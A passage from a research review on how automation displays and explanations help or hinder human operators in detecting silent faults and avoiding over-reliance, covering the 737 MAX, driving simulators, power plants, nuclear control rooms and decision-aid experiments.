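Designers can give operators a comparison that the MAX pilots lacked, between the system's picture of the world and the world itself. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for designing automation that people work with. The last is that a display must reveal how the two differ, even when the system has not detected the difference.

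A display cannot directly show a fault that the system has not detected. If the system had accurate information about the situation, it could correct the automation itself. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the system's data, goals and model of the situation beside related information from other sources, so that the operator can compare them. They give the example of an autonomous car with mud on its sensors, which might interpret a clear road as full of obstacles. If a screen showed those obstacles, the driver could see the error by comparing the screen with the view through the windscreen.

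For the 737 MAX, such a display might have had three parts:

- the input: the angle of attack from the left sensor, marked as the value MCAS was using
- the interpretation: close to a stall, so trim the nose down
- independent evidence: the right sensor's reading, and an estimate of the angle of attack from the aircraft's movement

In steady flight with the wings level, a pilot can roughly estimate the angle of attack by subtracting the climb angle from the angle of the nose above the horizon. If the nose is 12 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 7 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 5 degrees. A sensor reading of 25 degrees is then almost certainly wrong, and the pilot can see this without knowing how MCAS works.

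The fourteen heuristics come from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners, eight in the first round and thirteen in the second. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation, so they are better evidence of what specialists consider good design than of what helps operators find faults. Following them also adds information to the display, and a crew whose control column is shaking may not look at a third number.

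### An independent monitor

Software can make the comparison continuously and draw the operator's attention to a large difference. Such a monitor predicts a sensor's reading from other sensors and a model of how the system behaves, then subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference, called the residual, should stay near zero apart from random noise.

The hard part is choosing how large a residual should trigger an alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the residual will be more than three standard deviations from zero, in one direction or the other, in 0.27 per cent of samples. That sounds rare. But with one independent sample a second, the monitor takes 3,600 samples an hour:

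3,600 × 0.0027 ≈ 9.7 false alarms an hour

One remedy, as with assumption checkers, is to wait for several exceedances in a row. If each sample has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, the average wait for k successive exceedances, in seconds, is:

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ

The same formula gives both the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real fault, because a fault raises p. For example, an error of three standard deviations puts the average residual on the threshold, so p becomes 0.5. The table gives the average waits.

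| Error caused by the fault | Alarm after one exceedance | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 6 minutes | 38 hours | 1.6 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 seconds | 46 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 seconds | 33 minutes | 24 hours |

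Waiting for three exceedances delays detection of a large error by about two seconds and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it makes the monitor almost useless for small errors. Averaging works better for those because it partly cancels out the noise but not a lasting error. The average of 25 independent samples has one fifth the standard deviation of a single sample, so an error of one standard deviation for a single sample is five standard deviations for the average. A monitor that checked such an average every 25 seconds, again with a threshold of three standard deviations, would usually catch this error within 50 seconds and give a false alarm about every two and a half hours.

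Whether a rate of false alarms is tolerable depends on how often real faults occur. If the sensor fails once a year, a monitor that waits for two exceedances will produce about 230 false alarms for every true one, and operators will soon learn to ignore it. If it waits for three, most alarms will be true. A system with 200 signals, each with its own two-exceedance monitor, would produce about five false alarms an hour.

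Real noise also tends to cluster, for instance in turbulence, so runs of exceedances will be more common than the table implies. An alarm shows only that measurement and prediction disagree. The sensor may be faulty, or the model may be out of date, for example after maintenance has changed how a pump behaves. An operator who sees both values and their sources may be able to tell which, so a monitor works best when it directs the operator to a mismatch display.

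### Silent failures in a driving simulator

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested similar displays with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The simulated car could steer and brake by itself, but the driver had to supervise it. In each of six events, the car failed to respond properly to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning.

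Each driver used one of four simulator displays. The first showed only the road. The second added coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected, the third added a green line showing its planned path, and the fourth added both. When the car failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both. Half the drivers in each group drove in daylight and half at night. Every driver met three hazards that were in plain view and three that were hidden behind something else at first.

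| Display | Self-rated situation awareness, compared with no display | Trust in the car, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Boxes and path | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, while trust ratings averaged 45.7 and ranged from 0 to 91. Boxes seem to have made drivers feel better informed, while the path seems to have made them trust the car more, even though it had repeatedly failed to avoid hazards. Drivers with both displays could see a mismatch most directly, as when the path ran through a pedestrian who had no box, but they rated their awareness lower than drivers with boxes alone did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two displays together were too cluttered.

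It is less certain that the displays helped drivers take over. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events for which the paper gives outcomes, and the display had no significant direct effect on success. A further analysis found an indirect effect, in which displays raised awareness and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that displays help by improving awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so those who succeeded may have rated their awareness higher because they had succeeded. The researchers warn that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

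The experiment had only twelve drivers per display and, by the researchers' estimate, a 43 per cent chance of finding a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Every driver had also practised with one silent failure beforehand, so none of the six events was a driver's first.

The paper contradicts itself on the effect of darkness. Its results show lower awareness at night, but its discussion reports higher awareness and attributes this to extra vigilance. The driving data fit the results better, since drivers at night succeeded less often and took over about 0.6 seconds later. These differences are to be expected if the displays depend on the driver's own view of the road. Drivers can notice that a box is missing only if they can see the pedestrian it should surround. For the same reason, boxes can't reveal that the system has failed to detect someone who is still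 behind a parked car.

### Five explanations in a power plant

Power-plant operators have no direct view of the processes they control, so they watch dozens or hundreds of sensor signals across several screens. A fault may appear as a small change in the relation between two of these signals. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard to help operators at a coal-fired plant in Boxberg, Germany, judge whether an apparent anomaly was real and where it came from.

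The software is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on data from normal operation, so it should reconstruct normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The dashboard explained each anomaly in several ways. In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators about the dashboard for roughly 15 minutes each.

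| Explanation | What the dashboard showed | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern | Helpful if someone had recorded the cause |
| Signal contributions | Each sensor's share of the anomaly | The top rating from all five |
| Actual and expected trend | The measured signal and its normal course, as two lines | Mostly "absolutely helpful" |
| Related alarms | Alarms from the same period | Helpful, because it saved a manual search |
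| Text summary | A short paragraph describing the anomaly | None, because the researchers added it after the interviews |

The operators' reasons are more informative than the ratings. They liked seeing each sensor's contribution because it told them where to send a colleague to look. The two trend lines saved them the work of finding a sensor's limits in one part of the control system and comparing them with readings in another. Both explanations start an investigation that ends with someone inspecting the machine, which provides independent evidence. One field operator pointed out that a person standing beside an engine can hear a strange noise that no control-room screen conveys.

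But the study did not measure whether operators found faults sooner or judged anomalies more accurately. Five people rated a tool that its developers had just presented to them. The tool ran on exported data, not in a live control room.

### When the explanation shares the fault

Users could easily overlook that the autoencoder calculates the dashboard's "expected" line from the current readings, including any false ones. If a sensor fails, its bad value may pull the expected line towards itself. The fault may also distort the reconstruction of healthy signals, so that the field operator goes to the wrong machine. Predicting each signal only from the others would stop a sensor's bad reading from affecting its own expected value, although a failed power supply could still corrupt several sensors together.

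Even a sound comparison can miss a slow fault. Suppose a sensor drifts by half a standard deviation a day, and the monitor relearns the normal range every night. The residual never grows beyond about half a standard deviation. After a month, the reading is wrong by 15 standard deviations, but the two lines on the display still nearly coincide.

Corrupted data can also make a wrong explanation more convincing, because it supplies several consistent reasons. An automatically generated explanation on the 737 MAX might have listed a high angle of attack, an active stall warning and a low-speed warning as reasons for the nose-down trim. Each would have accurately reflected what the computers had registered, but all three came from the same sensor.

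Three stall warnings can mislead a pilot if they all come from one sensor. Suppose the odds of a stall are 1 to 100 before any warning, and each warning is ten times as likely in a stall as in normal flight. A pilot who treats the three warnings as independent multiplies the odds by 1,000 and concludes that a stall is ten times as likely as not. But if one sensor produces all three, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are still 10 to 1 against a stall. A steady climb with rising speed is much better evidence about whether the aircraft is stalling, because it doesn't depend on that sensor.

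An explanation should therefore identify the sources of its evidence and group indications that share a source. "Three warnings, all from the left angle-of-attack sensor" would have suggested a very different diagnosis from three separate alarms. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly ask designers to distinguish data that only the automation has, data that only people have, and data that both share. Data that only people have give the operator the best chance of finding a silent fault. Drivers usually have plenty of such data, but the operator of a rover in a sealed waste store may see the drums only through the rover's own camera, and would need a second camera on the wall to notice what the first one misses.

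In many experiments on explanations, researchers write the messages themselves, knowing exactly what is wrong, so the messages are more accurate than any a real system could produce during a silent fault. A realistic test would corrupt the sensor data first, generate explanations from the corrupted data, and measure how many operators reject a fluent, consistent but false account of what the system is doing.

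## Do explanations improve situation awareness?

Designers add explanations to displays partly because they hope operators will notice more, understand what they see better and anticipate what comes next. Since about 2014, researchers have tested this by giving some people more information about the automation than others and comparing the groups' situation awareness.

### What each level of display contains

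Chen and colleagues' 2014 Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model uses Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to specify what displays should show about an agent. In this literature, an agent is automation that pursues a goal with some independence, such as a robot or a planning program. A Level 1 display shows the agent's current state, goal and actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

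Suppose the waste-store rover sets out to measure twelve drums but turns back after nine. The table gives a hypothetical display for each level.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 9 of 12 drums measured. Battery 38%. Driving to charger. |
| Level 2 adds | Each drum now uses 6% of the battery instead of 4%. Three more drums and the trip back would need 40%. |
| Level 3 adds | Expected battery on reaching the charger: 16%, give or take 3 points. Last three drums about 90 minutes late. |

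The Level 2 reason reveals a capability change, the higher power use, only because it altered the plan. With 60 per cent left in the battery, the rover would have carried on, and its stated reasons might not have included power. A Level 3 forecast might still have revealed the change. At the usual 4 per cent per drum, the forecast would show the battery falling from 60 to 48 per cent over the last three drums, but it would actually fall to 42. If such forecasts are normally right to within two points, a six-point shortfall is hard to dismiss. The forecast has to stay on the screen long enough for the operator to compare it with the result.

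A Level 3 SAT display does not guarantee Level 3 awareness, because SAT's levels describe what a screen shows, while Endsley's describe what a person knows. Designers also disagree about what belongs at each SAT level. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies within single interfaces and even between interfaces from the laboratory that proposed the model. Of the five publications they checked for effects on awareness, three reported no awareness results, one found no effect, and one found several of the predicted gains. Skraaning and colleagues call those gains small, but the effect sizes they print (η² of 0.6 to 0.7) would be very large, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

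### Seventeen experiments

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) more broadly reviews experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They searched for studies published between 2000 and January 2021 and kept 17 of 1,575 papers. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model.

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. The instruments were SAGAT, SART, a rating of confidence in one's own awareness, and the Process Overview Measure, a test for process-control operators. The table groups the nine by task.

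| Task | Studies | Effect of more transparency on awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising drones | 2 | Gain in both |
| Planning a mission with a helicopter and drones | 1 | Gain on SAGAT, none on SART |
| Running a nuclear plant | 1 (three experiments) | Gain in one experiment |
| Monitoring a robot that accompanies soldiers | 3 | Gain in comprehension and projection in one, none in two |
| Guiding a robot along a track | 1 | None |
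| Monitoring a self-driving vehicle | 1 | None |

Of the nine studies, five found some gain, though two of these had mixed results, and four found none. If transparency never helped, about one test in forty would show a significant gain by chance. Several of the studies ran more than one test, and journals tend to favour positive results, but chance would still not easily produce gains in five of nine studies.

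The studies that found no gain are hard to interpret, because samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and the smaller experiments could have missed a real effect. Some displays also added very little information. In the track experiment, a typical message from the less transparent robot was "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". The more transparent version added that the purpose was to avoid a collision, which most people would have guessed.

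The two drone studies are the most relevant to capability changes. One message in these studies was "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path", which tells the operator what the drone needs help with and what it can still do. People who received such information reported better awareness and a lower workload, but they did not have to discover the limitation themselves because the drone announced it.

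Results also depended on the operator's job. Van de Merwe and colleagues report benefits for people who judge an agent's proposals and for people who supervise automation and step in when necessary. For people who only monitor, the evidence is unclear, and most of those studies did not measure operator performance. Waiting for a fault in normally reliable automation is mostly monitoring, so the evidence is weakest for the task most relevant to this report. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. Only four used people with relevant experience, and two of those four used ordinary car drivers.

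A meta-analysis can estimate how large the benefits are, which counting studies cannot do. In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) set out to quantify them for use in models of human performance. Later papers cite this work, along with narrative reviews, as evidence that people use transparent automation more accurately without taking longer or perceiving a higher workload. For capability changes, a pooled estimate is useful only if it separates routine operation from automation failure, because a display could help people use working automation but not help them when it fails.

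Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, reached a more cautious result. Ten studies of task performance were not enough to conclude that transparency improves it on average. This is not proof that transparency has no effect, and the variety of displays may be part of the reason. Suppose the true benefit differs between displays with a standard deviation of 0.5, in the standardised units that meta-analyses use. Even if all ten experiments measured their own display perfectly, the average would have a standard error of:

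0.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.16

The analysis could then not distinguish an average benefit below about 0.3 from none. To detect a smaller benefit, researchers would need more displays or more similar ones. Testing more people on the same ten displays would not help.

### Two kinds of automation in a nuclear control room

The most realistic experiments used licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them.

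The first two concerned the many small automatic functions that act on individual parts of a plant. An interlock, for example, blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, and a controller keeps a value such as a tank level steady. These functions can confuse operators when the displays don't show them. If a pump won't start, operators may not know whether it is broken or an interlock is blocking it.

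The transparent interfaces showed automatic activity beside the component it affected. They also had separate displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and gave spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with these interfaces responded faster to minor and major plant upsets and detected more process deviations. They also achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence, and found the work less complex.

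Self-rated awareness, measured with SART, improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the first experiment, crews performed better with the transparent interface but did not rate their awareness any higher, so the ratings alone would not have shown the interface's benefit.

In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. Crews with the less transparent version had to work out what was happening from the plant's measurements. Crews with the more transparent version had two additional displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, the list of actions to be taken, and past and ongoing activity.

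This time, the additional displays did not improve awareness, workload, goal achievement or self-rated performance. Crews with the displays also detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have had enough capacity to monitor both the agent and the plant, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. The content may also have mattered. In the first two experiments, the new information explained the behaviour of a component the operators were working with, whereas a list of procedure steps shows only how far the agent has got. An operator can see from the list that the agent has started a pump, but not whether the pump is running properly, and so can follow the list closely and still miss a problem in the plant.

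The three experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the third changed the type of automation, the crew's job and the measure of awareness at once. Separate displays are unlikely to be the whole reason, since the earlier transparent interfaces also included some. A useful follow-up would keep the procedure automation but show each of its actions beside the component concerned. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to agents.

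### Pilots, passengers and spacecraft

The US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that transparency does harm. In its experiment, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a moving circle and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload and could take over tasks when it rose too high.

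In the transparent condition, an additional panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching automation on and off, and let the aviator adjust some of the rules. In the opaque condition, aviators saw only the switches. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the software suggested automating a task and the aviator decided, or forced, where the software took control by itself. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session in each of the four combinations, with pauses for SAGAT questions.

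Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload and reduced comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. But their table of average SAGAT scores (0 to 1) supports only part of this.

| Level of awareness | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
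| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was indeed lower with the transparent panel, averaging 0.70 against 0.78, but projection was more than twice as high, at 0.63 against 0.29. Only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to lights, differed significantly between the displays. Both were better with the transparent panel once the table's reverse scoring is undone, but here too the report describes the transparent panel as worse. The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly. Either the table contains errors or several of the conclusions are reversed, so the report is weak support for hiding information from pilots.

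The handoff result is more consistent. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when aviators decided on the handoff themselves and 0.64 when the software took over. One comprehension question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and aviators who had made the switch themselves would probably remember. Asking for consent can therefore keep operators informed without giving them another panel to read.

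Vogl and colleagues did not test whether explanations help operators detect a change in the automation's capability, because they held its reliability steady at a target of about 80 per cent (85 per cent for tracking). The panel also explained why the software was offering help, but not how well it was doing the tasks it had taken over.

A larger study gave explanations to passengers instead of pilots. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 online participants six short videos of rides in an automated car. Some received no explanation, and the rest received one of three levels of explanation as text, with or without a synthetic voice. In one video, the car stops abruptly and a pedestrian then crosses the road. The messages were:

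- Level 1: "Running pedestrian detected"
- Level 2 added: "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"
- Level 3 added: "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"

Each video paused for one question each on perception, comprehension and projection, so the maximum score over the six videos was 18. Participants scored higher with any of the three levels of explanation than with none, but scores did not differ significantly between the three levels. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people who read the Level 2 message had already worked out the danger for themselves.

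The questions may also have favoured anyone who received a message. One sample question asked which road user was in front of the car, and a message such as "Running pedestrian detected" nearly answers that kind of question, so the scores partly reflect whether people read and remembered the text. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, whereas a real passenger might be looking at a phone.

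Participants learned why the car in the videos did something unexpected, such as stopping for an emergency vehicle or changing lanes early because of heavy traffic. The car had no faults and nobody could take over, so the study does not show whether such messages help people recognise when a fault is making a car behave oddly.

These studies mostly compared more information with less. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) instead compares types of explanation, which is closer to the choice a designer faces. It uses a dynamic simulator and measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference, but does not list fault detection time as a separate outcome.

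### Attention, workload and time

Explanations take time to read, but studies have usually not detected an increase in workload. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only two studies found an increase. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The other studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. In the vehicle study, people with Level 2 explanations reported a higher workload than people with Level 1 explanations or none, but those with Level 3 explanations, who had even more to read, did not.

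Workload ratings can also fail to reveal misdirected attention. In the third nuclear experiment, crews with the additional displays reported no higher workload than the others but overlooked more deviations in the plant. They may have worked just as hard but paid attention to the wrong information.

Transparency shortened response times in several of the reviewed studies, but it slowed people's responses to the agent's plans in one experiment on controlling several unmanned vehicles. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to decide on an automated recommendation. Transparency made their decisions more accurate but did not offset the harm done by the shorter time limit.

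People who decide faster by checking the automation less may also be slower to notice when it becomes less reliable. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that greater transparency reduced both decision times and how often people verified the automation. Airline pilots in one of the reviewed experiments also checked proposed flight plans less when the display was more transparent. Checking less is efficient while the automation works, but checks also provide the evidence that reliability has fallen. An operator who checks half as often because the explanation is reassuring will therefore take about twice as long to detect a drop.

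An explanation can avoid this effect by showing evidence that the operator can compare with an independent source, because reading it is then a form of checking. If the explanation only summarizes the system's reasons and the operator cannot test them, it saves the same time but leaves the operator with less evidence.

### From awareness to detection

Higher awareness scores would matter most here if they meant that operators noticed capability changes sooner, but none of the experiments above reports how long operators took to notice that automation had lost an ability. The table shows what the experiments measured instead.

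| Experiment | What changed during the task | Closest measure of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Drone supervision | Hazards appeared | Time to begin evasive manoeuvres |
| Nuclear, first and second | Upsets occurred in the plant | Response time, deviations detected |
| Nuclear, third | Upsets occurred during an automated start-up | Deviations detected |
| Army aviation | Tasks passed between pilot and software | Correct answers about which tasks had been automated |
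| Automated car videos | Traffic conditions | None |

The first two nuclear experiments provide the closest evidence, because crews with the transparent interface noticed problems in the plant sooner. They might also have spotted a failed interlock sooner. But a plant upset usually disturbs measurements that operators already watch, while an interlock can fail without disturbing anything until someone needs it.

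An awareness score averaged over many questions cannot show whether operators know which function was lost, because a display can raise the average by improving their other answers. In the earlier driving experiment with silent failures, boxes around detected objects raised self-rated awareness, but the displays had no significant direct effect on successful takeovers.

Researchers could test the connection between awareness and fault detection by adding awareness questions to a fault-injection study. Some crews would work without interruption after the fault, and their first unprompted report of it would give the detection time. For the other crews, the simulation would freeze shortly after the fault and they would answer questions about what the automation could still do. These crews could not also provide a detection time, since the questions might alert them to the fault. If an explanation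 improved the second group's answers about the lost function but did not shorten the first group's detection times, awareness scores would be a poor substitute for measuring detection.

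## Do explanations reduce over-reliance or increase it?

Loft and colleagues found that people sometimes check a system less when they can see more of its reasoning. Whether an explanation has this effect depends partly on how it changes the time and effort checking takes and the benefits of doing it.

### When checking pays

Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs an operator 50 units, which could be money, time or damage, and that checking an output costs 6. If a check always reveals an error, it pays when:

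believed chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

An operator who thinks that 10 per cent of outputs are wrong expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5 units on each unchecked output. That is less than the 6 units lost by checking, so checking isn't worthwhile. At an error rate of 40 per cent, the expected loss is 20 units, and checking is well worth it. The break-even error rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12 per cent.

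*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes models of human supervision of machines, which similarly assume that people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. But operators can act only on the error rate they believe in. If a silent fault raises the true rate from 10 to 40 per cent and the operator still believes it is 10, the operator keeps accepting outputs unchecked and loses an average of 20 units on each, compared with 6 for checking.

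An explanation can change this decision for better or worse:

| Situation | Believed error rate | Cost of a check | Break-even error rate | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 6 | 12% | No |
| The explanation makes checking twice as easy | 10% | 3 | 6% | Yes |
| The explanation reveals the fault | 40% | 6 | 12% | Yes |
| The operator suspected the fault, but a persuasive explanation is reassuring | 10%, down from 40% | 6 | 12% | No |

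The calculation leaves out what operators learn about reliability by checking. An operator who follows the rule strictly at a 10 per cent error rate will check nothing and never discover the fault. Checking one output in ten would lose only 0.1 units per output on average, because each check uses 6 units and saves an average of 5. Once the error rate has risen to 40 per cent, an operator who knows this saves a net 14 units per output by checking everything.

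### Explanations as a cheaper check

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a cost-benefit argument to explain why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. If testing an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to test it. Fok and Weld argued the same year for the verification account, in which explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer.

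Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in their experiments. A line drawn along the proposed route is quick to check, because anyone can see where it crosses a wall, while a written list of turns takes much longer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that the maze experiments measured acceptance of wrong predictions. Acceptance is only indirect evidence of checking, since a person can check an answer and still accept a wrong one.

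If the account is right, an explanation that makes errors easy to see should help people reject wrong advice. Two experiments on choosing uninhabited vehicles test this well because they measured how often people accepted correct advice separately from how often they rejected wrong advice.

### Choosing between uninhabited vehicles

Gegoff and colleagues had 193 students and members of the public choose between two vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, changed these values. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

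All participants saw the program's final scores for both vehicles. The high-transparency display also showed which hazards the program had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the program had left out a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map, which participants could use as an independent check.

The program was 65 per cent reliable for half the participants and 90 per cent reliable for the other half. Participants learned after each mission whether the program had been right. They also had to judge whether the program's information was accurate, and a response counted as a hit only if they accepted a correct plan and got this judgement right.

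The additional information raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and shortened correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Without it, people had fewer hits with the less reliable program than with the more reliable one. The explanation prevented this under-reliance, so that people did about equally well with both programs.

The high-transparency display did not reduce over-reliance on the more reliable program. People rejected 65 per cent of that program's wrong plans with the high-transparency display and 67 per cent with the simpler one, so the additional information made no real difference. With the high-transparency display, they rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable program's wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked at the additional information less closely when the program was usually right, which would fit with people weighing the effort of checking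 against its benefit. But the researchers did not record where people looked, and the result would have been the same if people had looked at the information without understanding it.

The drop from 76 to 65 per cent is also uncertain. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the wider test of whether transparency altered the effect of reliability was not (p = 0.12). The more reliable program gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and its plan was still correct on some of those, so each person had few chances to reject a wrong plan.

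Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task with a program that was 75 per cent reliable. Each student completed 100 missions with little information about the program's reasoning and 100 with much more. About half also saw a confidence rating, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers told them these ratings meant 60 and 90 per cent, which matched how often the program was right at each rating.

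| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% |
| Low transparency with confidence | 87% | 72% |
| High transparency with confidence | 91% | 73% |

Transparency again helped people accept correct advice but did almost nothing to help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program in general. The confidence labels had no overall effect on how often people accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice, although people did use them. When recommendations were labelled somewhat confident rather than highly confident, participants rejected more of the wrong ones (74 against 64 per cent) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (87 against 91 per cent).

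The two labels correspond to the error rates of 40 and 10 per cent in the cost calculation, so it was reasonable to check more when confidence was lower. These labels were accurate, but after a silent fault the program might still describe its advice as "highly confident" when that advice was wrong 40 per cent of the time, which would discourage checks that had become worthwhile.

### Instructions and confidence figures for a ship

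In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had a program advise students whether to turn a simulated ship left or right to avoid a collision. In an earlier study, participants had often refused correct advice to turn left, because the navigation rules they had learned favoured turning right.

For a new experiment with 72 students, the researchers built those rules into the program and told participants that they had done so. Participants followed 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left, up from 48 per cent in the earlier study, and 68 per cent of wrong advice, down from 85 per cent. The instructions may not explain these apparent improvements, because the program had also changed and the comparison is between separate studies. Each participant also received only four wrong recommendations.

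In a second experiment, half of 56 students saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. They followed 60.6 per cent of the wrong advice and the other students followed 51.3 per cent, but this difference was not significant. The figures also did not change trust or how safely the students steered. Pharmer and colleagues had expected a benefit, partly because the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues had found that transparency usually increases reliance on automation.

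The figures themselves may explain the result. The table compares them with the program's actual errors when it recommended a turn. The last column combines both groups.

| Situation | Displayed confidence | Advice that was wrong | Advice people followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 0% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 27% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 41% | 64% |

The figures ranked the situations correctly but greatly understated the differences between them. With the costs assumed above, someone who believed the figures would check every time, because they all imply an error rate of at least 20 per cent, so the display would make no difference to the decision. People without the figures also followed the advice less in difficult situations, perhaps because they could see the difficulty or had learned from the results.

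### RoboLeader and the age of information

The clearest case of an explanation reducing over-reliance comes from Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*. In this study, 60 people supervised three vehicles in a simulated military convoy. A program called RoboLeader helped them by suggesting route changes when it received reports of danger. Six of its 18 suggestions were wrong. Participants could recognise these from their commander's messages, which sometimes contained newer information than RoboLeader had.

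One group saw only the suggestions. Another also saw the reason for each suggestion, and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was, for example four hours.

| Information from RoboLeader | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct suggestions rejected (of 12) | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
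| Suggestion, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

When suggestions came with reasons, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong ones and did not reject significantly more correct ones. This fits the verification account, because a reason gave people a specific claim to check against the commander's messages, while without one they had to guess which message mattered.

Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright had chosen age as an example of information a designer might include that users wouldn't know how to use. A report's age helps indicate whether the danger still exists, but participants had no rule for deciding when a report was too old. Wright concludes that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. The longer message might also have distracted participants from the reason, and the experiment cannot separate these two possible causes.

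A second experiment gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, although adding the ambiguous information again seemed to increase it. Participants who had information about both routes rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whether or not they saw its reasons. Better information about the environment may therefore provide some of the benefit that designers expect from explanations.

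### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

RoboLeader's messages were short and scripted, but large language models (LLMs) can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such arguments with a list of the probabilities the AI assigned to each possible answer.

One task used visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four. The researchers counted a recovery when someone rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one.

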